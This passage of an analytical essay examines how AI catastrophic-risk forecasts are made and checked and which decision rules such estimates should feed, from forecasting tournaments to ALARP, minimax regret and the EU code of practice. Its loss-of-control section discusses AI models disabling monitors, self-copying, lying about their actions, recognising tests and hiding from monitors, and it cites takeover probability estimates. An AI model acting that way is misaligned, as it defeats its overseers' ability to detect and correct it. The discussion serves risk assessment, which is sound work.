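Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. That forecast was badly wrong, but the error doesn't settle whether 1.5% is right. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, the result will favour 0.3% over 1.5% by a ratio of only 1.012 to 1, which is almost no evidence. If the annual rate stayed constant, it would take about 245 years to expect a ratio of 20 to 1. Even an epidemic might not settle the question, because its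 origin could be disputed. People still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

A second test went wrong in the opposite direction. The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus, some with the internet alone and some with AI models as well. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

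| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference was about one person, so the trial can't show that AI made novices worse, but it rules out anything close to 27%. The people who knew the most about laboratory work made the worst predictions, although the groups were small.

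Forecasters were too slow to expect high scores from AI models on biology tests and too quick to expect practical help from the models. No simple correction, such as raising every estimate, would fix both errors.

The trial results hardly changed their estimates of the final harm. The median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 people who answered again didn't change their figure. That may be reasonable, because they had to consider attackers with more training, more time and better AI models than the trial tested. But it also means that finding a large error in one factor can leave the estimate of the catastrophe almost unchanged.

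Conditional forecasts can also be checked for consistency with later estimates. In the first study, the experts said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had already done so when Parry and colleagues ran their survey, but their participants still gave a starting estimate of 0.3%. They were mostly different people answering a slightly different question, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone contradicted themselves. Still, anyone who had planned safeguards around a rise to 1.5% would want to know why the later estimate was lower.

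### Does accuracy on ordinary questions carry over?

If people who forecast well on ordinary questions also judged catastrophes better, their record on ordinary questions would be a good reason to trust their estimates of catastrophes. The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. Of these, 38 had known answers by the time the Forecasting Research Institute reported the early results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

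The correlations between accuracy on those questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Forecasting skill therefore couldn't settle who was right about long-term risk, though it may still be useful for predicting catastrophes. Individuals also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Both formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and they would do equally well on catastrophes until the first one occurred.

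Forecasters did poorly on questions about AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI actually made on four benchmarks, and experts gave it 24.6%. Superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened. One surprise could be chance, but several in the same direction suggest that they misjudged the trend.

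In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of the best AI systems from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the people had worked largely alone with little chance to update. One earlier AI model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so it may have mostly copied them. This matters a great deal for forecasts of catastrophes, because there is no well-informed market to copy.

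### AIRO and agreement between forecasts

In September 2026 the institute began publishing AI models' forecasts of catastrophes on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). According to the project's page (*AIRO*, 2026), each model searches the web every week, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

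The launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), compares the results with those of the institute's expert panel, which answered a similar question in May and June. Both concern a catastrophe caused by AI that kills about a tenth of humanity or more:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
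| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AIRO is cheap to run and can cover many dates and sizes of harm, including smaller incidents that will allow some forecasts to be checked sooner. But its estimate for 2050 ranges from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). It also puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months at only 0.01%, while implying an average yearly risk about 14 times as high over the following three years. That could be right if AI improves quickly, but it means we can't learn much about the accuracy of the later forecasts by checking the near-term ones.

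The dashboard always uses the highest-scoring eligible AI models, so its forecasters will change. If the estimate for 2030 rises to 1% after a new model joins, the danger may have grown, or the new model may be more pessimistic. The institute could distinguish these explanations by asking the old and new models the same questions in the same week.

It is tempting to treat agreement as confirmation, since AIRO's 0.47% and the panel's 0.3% are close. But AI models learn from much of the same text, and those that search the web can find the panel's published answers. If the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

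n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of four AI models have a correlation of 0.8, their average estimate is only about as informative as the average of 1.2 independent estimates. Two risk models that share a benchmark and a set of experts also have correlated errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one must be wrong.

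Estimates sometimes differ enormously. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, the mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. MIT's definition of catastrophe is much broader than the institute's and includes $100 billion in damage and the collapse of democratic norms. MIT also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reports medians.

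One advantage of high estimates is that a few years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against them. By the end of 2030, people will have a fair idea whether 85% was too high, at least for deaths and financial losses, but they won't be able to tell whether 0.3% was too high.

### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to point to similar cases, as an insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use a physical theory, as astronomers do, and no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement backed by a good track record, but they argue that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates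 rare risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster, F, who always states the true probability, and another, G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. G could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that showing F is better would take about a hundred million forecasts from each using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

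Those figures are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so chance differences in outcomes obscure the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, and only the 1,000 or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. A tournament could plausibly ask 1,000 questions about rare events such as bank failures and large earthquakes. The argument that exaggeration is "empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong for rare events in general, but it still holds for AI catastrophes, because the forecasters would have to show that skill at predicting events like earthquakes also applies to AI.

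Researchers have tried to avoid the long wait for outcomes by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. This has worked for some questions about Covid-19 policy. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method rewards accuracy only if more effort brings people closer to the truth. When there is little evidence to find, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to start from the last published median.

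Narayanan and Kapoor also expect estimates to be too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to work on it or to take up forecasting, and the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites separate evidence that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. Estimates can also be too low, as the forecasts of AI progress showed. Narayanan and Kapoor leave such errors aside because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict freedom. That political view doesn't make the estimates more likely to be too high.

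Their argument is narrower than its title might suggest. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and they favour forecasting AI milestones and economic effects. Most of their objections don't apply to an estimate of added ransomware losses, because it can draw on past cases. Those objections apply fully to an estimate of extinction and to some extent to the 1.5% estimate for an epidemic.

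One reader replied to the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, and that policies should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who was right about AI progress. Forecasts of AI progress can be checked this way, but the tournament found no link between accuracy on such forecasts and views on catastrophe.

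Another reader raised the problem that AI risk can't be estimated as if nobody would try to reduce it, and the replies don't solve this. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, but companies make AI products controllable partly because customers want that. A stated probability of an AI catastrophe therefore includes a guess about how people will respond, and publishing it may change the response. If a government acts on a 10% estimate and no catastrophe occurs, the estimate may have been wrong, or the action may have worked.

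### A stated 10% risk of extinction

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Gold (2026), a software engineer, called such claims "wildly irresponsible" in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Gold argued that the public takes a percentage from someone with Hubinger's job title as an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of predicting extinction and no data or model supports the number. In Gold's view, people can warn about AI without making up a probability.

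Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10–20% but said that anybody who makes such an estimate "is really just making a wild guess". Scribner also lists estimates from about 20% (Elon Musk) to 99.99% (the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). It isn't always clear which outcome an estimate refers to. For example, Scribner describes the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a 10–25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as a 25% chance of human extinction.

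Waiting won't resolve the dispute either. Ten years without extinction would favour an estimate of 0.1% over one of 10% by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, and if extinction did occur, no one would be left to record it. The best available comparison for now is with the institute's median expert, who gave a 2% probability by 2050 to a much less extreme outcome. Hubinger's view is therefore unusual, though not necessarily wrong.

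Gold is right that a bare number can mislead. But Gold's own claim that AI poses "serious risks" implies that the probability isn't negligible, and leaves readers to guess how high it is. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) makes a similar point against Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had called superforecasting research a "masquerade". It questions whether anyone can justify extreme precautions against rare disasters without tacitly judging how likely those disasters are. It is probably better to publish the number with its definition, the reasoning behind it and the spread of opinion, so that readers can see that it is a judgement and identify the parts they reject.

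### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All of these forecasts cover only what somebody thought to ask about. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle comes before forecasting, because analysts can't list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to detect it. For AI, some of the harms themselves are unknown. People also tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst they have seen, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

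Possible catastrophes include those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI catastrophe, each with a 0.1% chance per year, and analysts have thought of six. Even with a perfect estimate for each of the six, they would report a total of about 0.6% when the true total is about 1%, so more accurate elicitation wouldn't help.

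Carpenter and colleagues propose having one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group, of insurance underwriters, estimate the probability and cost of each, so that the people who invent a disaster don't also decide how likely it is. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency, since a vague worry has to become a specific chain of events before it gets a probability.

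In 2024, the US government asked insurers that cover terrorism to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had ever happened. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) wants the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

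The comparison supports estimates of severity but not of likelihood. The Atlanta question is about how much an attack would cost if it happened, which insurers can estimate from the buildings and workers they cover. Those records don't show how likely an attack is, because that depends on what a terrorist decides. An AI version could produce useful severity figures, such as the cost of a week without a major cloud provider, and outsiders could compare the figures from different insurers. Estimates of likelihood would still depend on judgement.

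It is also hard to know when a list of scenarios is long enough. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and the same method might work here. If one team writes 20 scenarios, another writes 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. But the method assumes that every scenario is equally easy to think of. If both teams have read the same books and neither thinks of anything new, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low.

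### Loss of control

These difficulties are worst for loss of control, where an AI model acts against the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. Jackson and colleagues write that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system fails, whereas frontier AI models do many kinds of work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Their research agenda covers only parts of the problem.

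A company can measure some of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe, such as how often an AI model disables a monitor, copies itself without permission or lies about what it has done. If the model does none of these things in 1,000 test attempts, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.3% per attempt. A model that makes a million comparable decisions a day could still misbehave about 3,000 times a day. The bound also applies only if the model behaves the same way in use as in the test, and it may not if it recognises that it is being tested.

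Near misses are less informative for AI models than for reactors or ransomware, because a company records only the attempts it catches. If monitors catch 90% of attempts, 45 recorded cases imply about five missed ones, but if they catch 10%, about 405 were missed. The company can estimate the catch rate by planting its own test cases, but a more capable AI model might hide in ways that the planted cases don't include. A fall in recorded incidents could therefore mean that AI models have become safer or that they have become better at hiding.

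## Which decision rule should a probability feed?

A decision rule sets in advance what a company does when an estimate of harm comes out high or low. Companies will keep releasing models while these estimates are still poor, so somebody has to choose a rule. The same estimate can pass one reasonable rule and fail another.

### Caps on a single figure

The simplest rules cap one figure taken from the estimate. As before, H is the harm in a year. Write L for the limit and Q₉₅ for the 95th percentile, the smallest amount that harm has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. A company releases the model only if:

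- expected harm is low enough: E[H] ≤ L
- large harm is unlikely enough: P(H > x) ≤ p
- an upper percentile is low enough: Q₉₅ ≤ L

Suppose that analysts give a model a 90% chance of doing $0.1 billion of harm in a year, a 9% chance of $2 billion and a 1% chance of $100 billion. (These figures are invented.) The expected harm is:

E[H] = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = $1.27 billion

| Figure | Value | Limit | Result |
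|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $1.27 billion | $1 billion | Fail |
| Median | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | Pass |
| 95th percentile | $2 billion | $1 billion | Fail |
| Chance of more than $10 billion | 1% | 2% | Pass |

A company that could choose its rule after seeing these figures could justify either decision.

The disaster accounts for $1 billion of the $1.27 billion, or 79%. If it cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the expected harm would rise to $10.27 billion, but the other three figures in the table, including the 99th percentile of $2 billion, would stay the same. A percentile doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Banks therefore also average the losses in the tail. The worst 5% of outcomes here average $21.6 billion, and would average about $202 billion if the disaster cost $1 trillion.

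A regulator can also set a probability limit for each amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule that allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths. The limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident with 100 deaths may have a yearly probability of only 1 in 10 million. If a limit for AI models fell at the same rate and allowed a 2% chance of more than $10 billion in harm, it would allow only a 0.08% chance of more than $50 billion. The model would fail because its chance of exceeding $50 billion is 1%.

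A cap on expected harm takes account of the tail, but the result depends on the probability of the disaster, which is the number analysts know least about. If that probability were 0.7% instead of 1%, with the difference going to the mildest outcome, the expected harm would be $0.97 billion and the model would pass. Nobody can tell 0.7% from 1% for an event that has never happened. The 2% limit on harm above $10 billion gives the same result for both, so it is less sensitive to this error.

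### Counting costs and benefits

None of these caps considers the cost of safety. Suppose the company can buy a safeguard for $0.5 billion that halves the harm in every outcome. Expected harm falls by $0.635 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying, and the model then meets the $1 billion cap. But the chance of more than $10 billion in harm is still 1%, because the disaster would still cost $50 billion. A company subject only to the 2% limit would have no reason to buy the safeguard.

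Under Britain's principle that some risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), an operator must buy a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, or as a formula, whenever:

cost ≤ D × reduction in expected harm

where D is greater than 1. Suppose that D is 3 and that the company can keep halving the harm for $0.5 billion each time. The first halving saves $635 million, the second $318 million and the third $159 million. A company that simply compared costs with savings would stop after the first. Under ALARP it would also have to buy the second, because three times $318 million is more than $500 million, but not the third. Koessler and colleagues report that critics find the principle vague and think that it can lead to harmful risk aversion and stifle innovation.

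A company could also weigh the benefits of the model, by choosing the option with the highest value of:

expected benefit − expected harm − cost of safeguards

If the model brings $3 billion of benefits, the net value is $1.73 billion for releasing it as it is, $1.865 billion for releasing it with one safeguard, and zero for holding it back. Under this rule, releasing the model with the safeguard is the best option. Releasing it without the safeguard still ranks above holding it back, even though the unprotected model exceeds the $1 billion cap.

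Weighing benefits makes sense in principle, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to highly uncertain, safety-critical decisions and has trouble with public goods and unquantifiable harms. The people who benefit may also differ from those who are harmed. Meta combined a fixed limit with weighing benefits in a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It said it would stop developing a model with a critical risk that it could not mitigate, and would consider both risks and benefits for models below that level.

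### Rules without probabilities

Economists speak of deep uncertainty when somebody can list the possible situations but can't credibly give them probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe two rules for such cases. Write w(a, s) for the net benefit of action a in situation s. The maximin rule picks the action with the best worst case:

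maximise over a: the minimum over s of w(a, s)

The minimax-regret rule compares each action with the best one available in the same situation. The difference is the regret, and the rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over a: the maximum over s of [best w in s − w(a, s)]

These are the regrets for the invented model, in billions of dollars, if its benefits are $3 billion:

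| Action | Harm of $0.1 billion | Harm of $2 billion | Harm of $100 billion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | 0 | 0.5 | 97 | 97 |
| Release with the safeguard | 0.45 | 0 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Hold back | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.9 |

Minimax regret and maximin both favour holding the model back. Minimax regret is less cautious because it also counts the benefits that the company gives up. Maximin would allow release with the safeguard only if the benefits were above $50.5 billion, whereas minimax regret would allow it above about $25 billion and comparing expected values would allow it above about $1.1 billion.

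Both rules would give the same answers even if the disaster had a probability of one in a trillion, so the result depends on which situations somebody puts on the list. Adding a $1 trillion disaster would raise the benefit that minimax regret requires from about $25 billion to about $250 billion. Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory doesn't rank these rules, and that the hard part is drawing up a realistic list. The list has to cover the real dangers without including situations that people know enough to rule out.

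Climate researchers use minimax regret where several credible models of the climate and the economy disagree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates how much worse each emissions policy would do than the best policy under each model, and finds that robust policies cut emissions faster. Climate models give analysts a reasonable list of situations in which to compare policies. For AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes such methods as largely untested.

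### Acting too early or too late

In nine years out of ten, the $500 million safeguard prevents only $50 million of harm. A manager who bought it would usually appear to have wasted $450 million, even though buying it was the right decision.

If a company restricts a model that was safe enough, it loses revenue and its customers lose a useful product, but it can usually lift the restriction later. If it releases a model that was too dangerous, the harm may be permanent, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Let p be the probability that a model is over the limit, C₁ the cost of restricting it needlessly and C₂ the cost of failing to restrict it when necessary. Restricting the model is better on average when:

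p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If a needless restriction costs $1 billion and a mistaken release costs $20 billion, the company should restrict the model whenever p is above 4.8%. At those costs, OpenAI was right to take precautions when it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, whether that meant a 5% chance or a 60% chance.

A company that expects to pay for only $2 billion of the harm, because the rest falls on other people, would restrict the model only if p were above 33%. Even with honest estimates and careful analysts, it would take far more risk than the public would want.

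### When more testing is worth the cost

Before deciding, a company can run more tests. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss from making the best use of a new signal. This value can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the signal, but it can be zero if no test result would change the decision.

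Suppose that the invented model has a 10% chance of possessing a certain dangerous ability, and that the disaster has a 10% chance of happening if it does and can't happen otherwise. That gives the same 1% as before. Without further testing, the best option is to release the model with the safeguard, for a net value of $1.865 billion. Now suppose a test can show for certain whether the model has the ability:

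- If it does (10%), expected harm is about $10.3 billion, and the company should hold the model back, for a value of zero.
- If it doesn't (90%), expected harm is about $0.27 billion, and the company should release the model without the safeguard, for a value of $2.73 billion.

The average is $2.456 billion, so it is worth spending up to $0.59 billion on the test, including the cost of any delay. A less reliable test that missed the ability one time in five and gave a false alarm one time in ten would be worth about $0.2 billion.

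The result also has to lead to action. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation programme that produced findings about a company's AI agent every two weeks, while the company updated the deployed agent only three times in five months. The study suggests that a lack of repairs was a bigger problem than a lack of information. More frequent tests would have helped little unless the company could act on them sooner.

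A cap can give companies a reason to avoid testing. The invented model passes the 2% limit on harm above $10 billion, because its estimate is 1%. The test has a 90% chance of lowering that estimate to zero, which gains the company nothing because the model already passes, and a 10% chance of raising it to 10%, which would make the model fail. A company that cares only about passing would skip the test. Under a $1 billion cap on expected harm, the same company would want to run it, because the model is failing and has a 90% chance of passing afterwards. To avoid this, a regulator could require the same tests whether or not a model already meets the limit.

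### Margins

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the margin should allow for tests that missed some of what a model can do, for improvements after the assessment, and for people getting around safeguards. Companies often leave this margin out. Koessler and colleagues think it should be larger when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

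A margin below a single limit makes a dangerous model less likely to pass by luck, but decisions can still flip back and forth when a company updates its estimate every month. Using two limits can make this less frequent. Suppose a company restricts a model when estimated harm goes above $1 billion a year, and lifts the restriction only when an estimate falls below $500 million. As in the earlier example, 90% of estimates are within a factor of three of the truth, and the true figure is $900 million. Once the company has restricted the model, the next estimate has a 56% chance of falling below $1 billion, which would lift the restriction if that were the only limit. It has a 19% chance of falling below $500 million.

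The drawback is that a model whose risk has fallen stays restricted longer. If new safeguards cut the true figure to $400 million, the next estimate would have a 63% chance of lifting the restriction, compared with 91% under the single limit. The delay is probably acceptable if releasing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a safe one.

### Many small risks and one large total

Limits on separate models can add up to a large total risk. If n models each have a probability p of causing a disaster, and they are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

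1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Twenty models that each just met a 2% limit would together have a 33% chance of causing at least one disaster in a year. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. The US aerospace industry once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. It replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total roughly the same.

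*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a probability cap for AI. The cap would apply to the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, which might last 18 months at full speed. Its example assumes that the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% at that speed, and that regulation could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, the 40% comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

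If three companies each took a 1% risk per month for 18 months, they would together have a 42% chance of causing the catastrophe. With six companies, the chance would be 66%. A government that wanted to limit the total would therefore have to lower the risk allowed to each company whenever a new competitor appeared. The AI Futures Project calls its own figure "enormously high" compared with aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour.

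A limit on risk can also conflict with a limit on delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's estimates. Without new safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the permitted level. At Gan's best guess, a company that put all its computing power into safety research could halve the risk every 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17 months to reach the permitted level. The deadline allows 18 months for development at full speed plus 12 months of delay, or 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's best guess, no plan can meet both limits.

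Gan also finds a plan that would meet both limits if research were somewhat more productive than this minimum. The company does safety research first, then repeats the full-speed development path later, when more computing power is available. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. These figures depend on the scenario, since nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. But whatever the exact figures, a cap on risk leaves the length of the delay uncertain, while a rule that fixes how much computing power goes to safety research makes the delay predictable but leaves the risk uncertain.

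Different kinds of risk are also hard to add up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies mostly judge each risk separately in their policies and rarely explain how to reach an overall decision. Nobody has settled whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that is safe in every other respect, or how to add a loss of privacy to a loss of life.

### Inform, but do not determine

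In 2024, Koessler and colleagues made the most detailed case for using risk thresholds. They distinguish two uses. In the direct use, a company estimates the risk before a major decision, such as releasing a model, and compares it with the threshold. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again.

In the indirect use, the company uses the risk threshold to choose its capability thresholds. It builds a risk model, works out which abilities would push the risk over the limit, and makes those abilities the trigger for safeguards. Suppose the limit is $1 billion of expected harm a year, and analysts estimate $0.3 billion for an AI model that can solve only easy hacking tasks, $0.8 billion for one that can solve medium tasks and $2.5 billion for one that can solve hard tasks. The company would require stronger safeguards before a model could solve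 the hard tasks. After that, it would only need to run the hacking test on each model, not estimate the harm again.

They give several arguments for risk thresholds:

- A risk threshold concerns the harm that society cares about, whereas a capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability.
- With a common unit, a company can apply the same standard to different dangers, instead of accidentally being strict about one and lax about another.
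- A threshold set beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad estimate.
- Regulators don't have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date.

Their main objection is that the estimates are unreliable, partly because companies know about their models' abilities while governments know more about possible attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. And because AI has so many uses, somebody has to decide which of its distant effects count.

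Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended in 2024 that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Risk estimates should "inform", but not "determine", the capability thresholds and the decisions. For example, a high estimate could oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking the release. A company could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too lenient given the estimates, if it had good reasons to distrust those estimates. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds more weight "if and when" estimates improve, and they want estimates to be more reliable the more a decision depends on them.

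### Have the estimates improved enough?

Estimates have become far more detailed since Koessler and colleagues' paper. They now include SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios and forecasts of fraud losses that people will soon be able to check.

More detail doesn't make an estimate more reliable. Nobody can yet check the risk models against the catastrophes they describe. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues write that plausible changes in the assumptions may significantly change the conclusions in some cases. Many of the estimates may also be lower bounds, which are a poor basis for a safety limit. In a separate paper from Berkeley, Jackson and colleagues found in January 2026 that there was no authoritative, widely accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risk.

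So the condition has not been met for a strict limit on the probability of a catastrophe, but it has partly been met for narrower decisions about common cybercrime, such as which of two safeguards prevents more fraud. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model against trials of people working with and without AI. These trials could improve estimates of novices' success rates, but would reveal little about how many people will attempt an attack.

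The other half of the 2024 advice has also become weaker. Koessler and colleagues preferred capability thresholds because test results were much less uncertain than risk estimates. Since then, leading models have reached the top of the scale on several tests, and some detect that they are being tested. Companies that can't rule out danger have started to treat their models as dangerous. Capability tests are still easier to run and repeat than estimates of harm, which is why the common cyber threshold proposed by Anterola and colleagues uses a capability test as its trigger. But in 2026 both kinds of evidence are flawed, which makes it more useful to have both.

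### Who decides what is acceptable?

An estimate that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster doesn't show whether that chance is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues describe three ways regulators have answered this question.

Some decision rules compare a risk with those people already accept, such as the risk of driving. Others compare an industry with its alternatives, as American regulators did when they compared nuclear power with coal. The comparison with driving is weak for AI catastrophes, because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while the victims of an engineered epidemic may never have used the model that helped cause it.

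Most regulators copy limits from other industries or countries. These limits agree fairly well on risks to one person, but not on large accidents. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a yearly probability of 1 in a million is acceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, while 1 in a billion is unacceptable under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. A yearly probability of 1 in 10 million would therefore be acceptable under the British limit and 100 times too high under the Swiss one.

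A few regulators use cost-benefit analysis. The maritime industry measured aviation's benefit by company revenue, calculated the benefit per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. AI companies' revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit, because it may leave out most of the value of a scientific discovery.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to set the limit, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) agrees that regulators should set it, through a democratic process. It reports that no AI developer had explicitly set such an overall limit, and advises companies to set their own and consult the public until regulators act. In a survey cited in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties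 should set such thresholds.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. Aviation regulators could start from an accident record and an existing public expectation of safety, but many uses of AI have neither. California's SB 53 doesn't specify an acceptable probability, so companies must choose one themselves, openly or not.

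The AI Futures Project's 1% a month is at least explicit, but it comes from an estimate of how far the United States could reduce the risk on its own without losing its lead over China. That may be the best available policy, but it doesn't mean anybody has agreed to a 40% chance of losing control of the future. American voters couldn't agree to it for everyone else, either. A model can cause harm in any country, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poorer one.

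## Who would produce, check and enforce a published estimate?

A company that sells an AI model has information about the harm the model does that nobody else has, such as records of misuse, but it also has the strongest incentive to give a low estimate. Companies still assess their own models, and as of December 2026 neither the European Union nor California nor New York requires them to publish a probability of harm.

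### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code.

Companies that sign the code must use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and must "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The code's examples include a score such as "moderate" and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. So one company could estimate a 1–2% chance of €10–20 billion in damage, another could write "moderate", and both could be following the code.

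Companies must also define tiers for four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", although companies may add risk estimates to the definition. For other risks, companies may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. The code therefore requires both tiers and estimates, but only the tiers have to be measurable. A company that replaced its capability tiers with a $1 billion cap on expected harm wouldn't comply.

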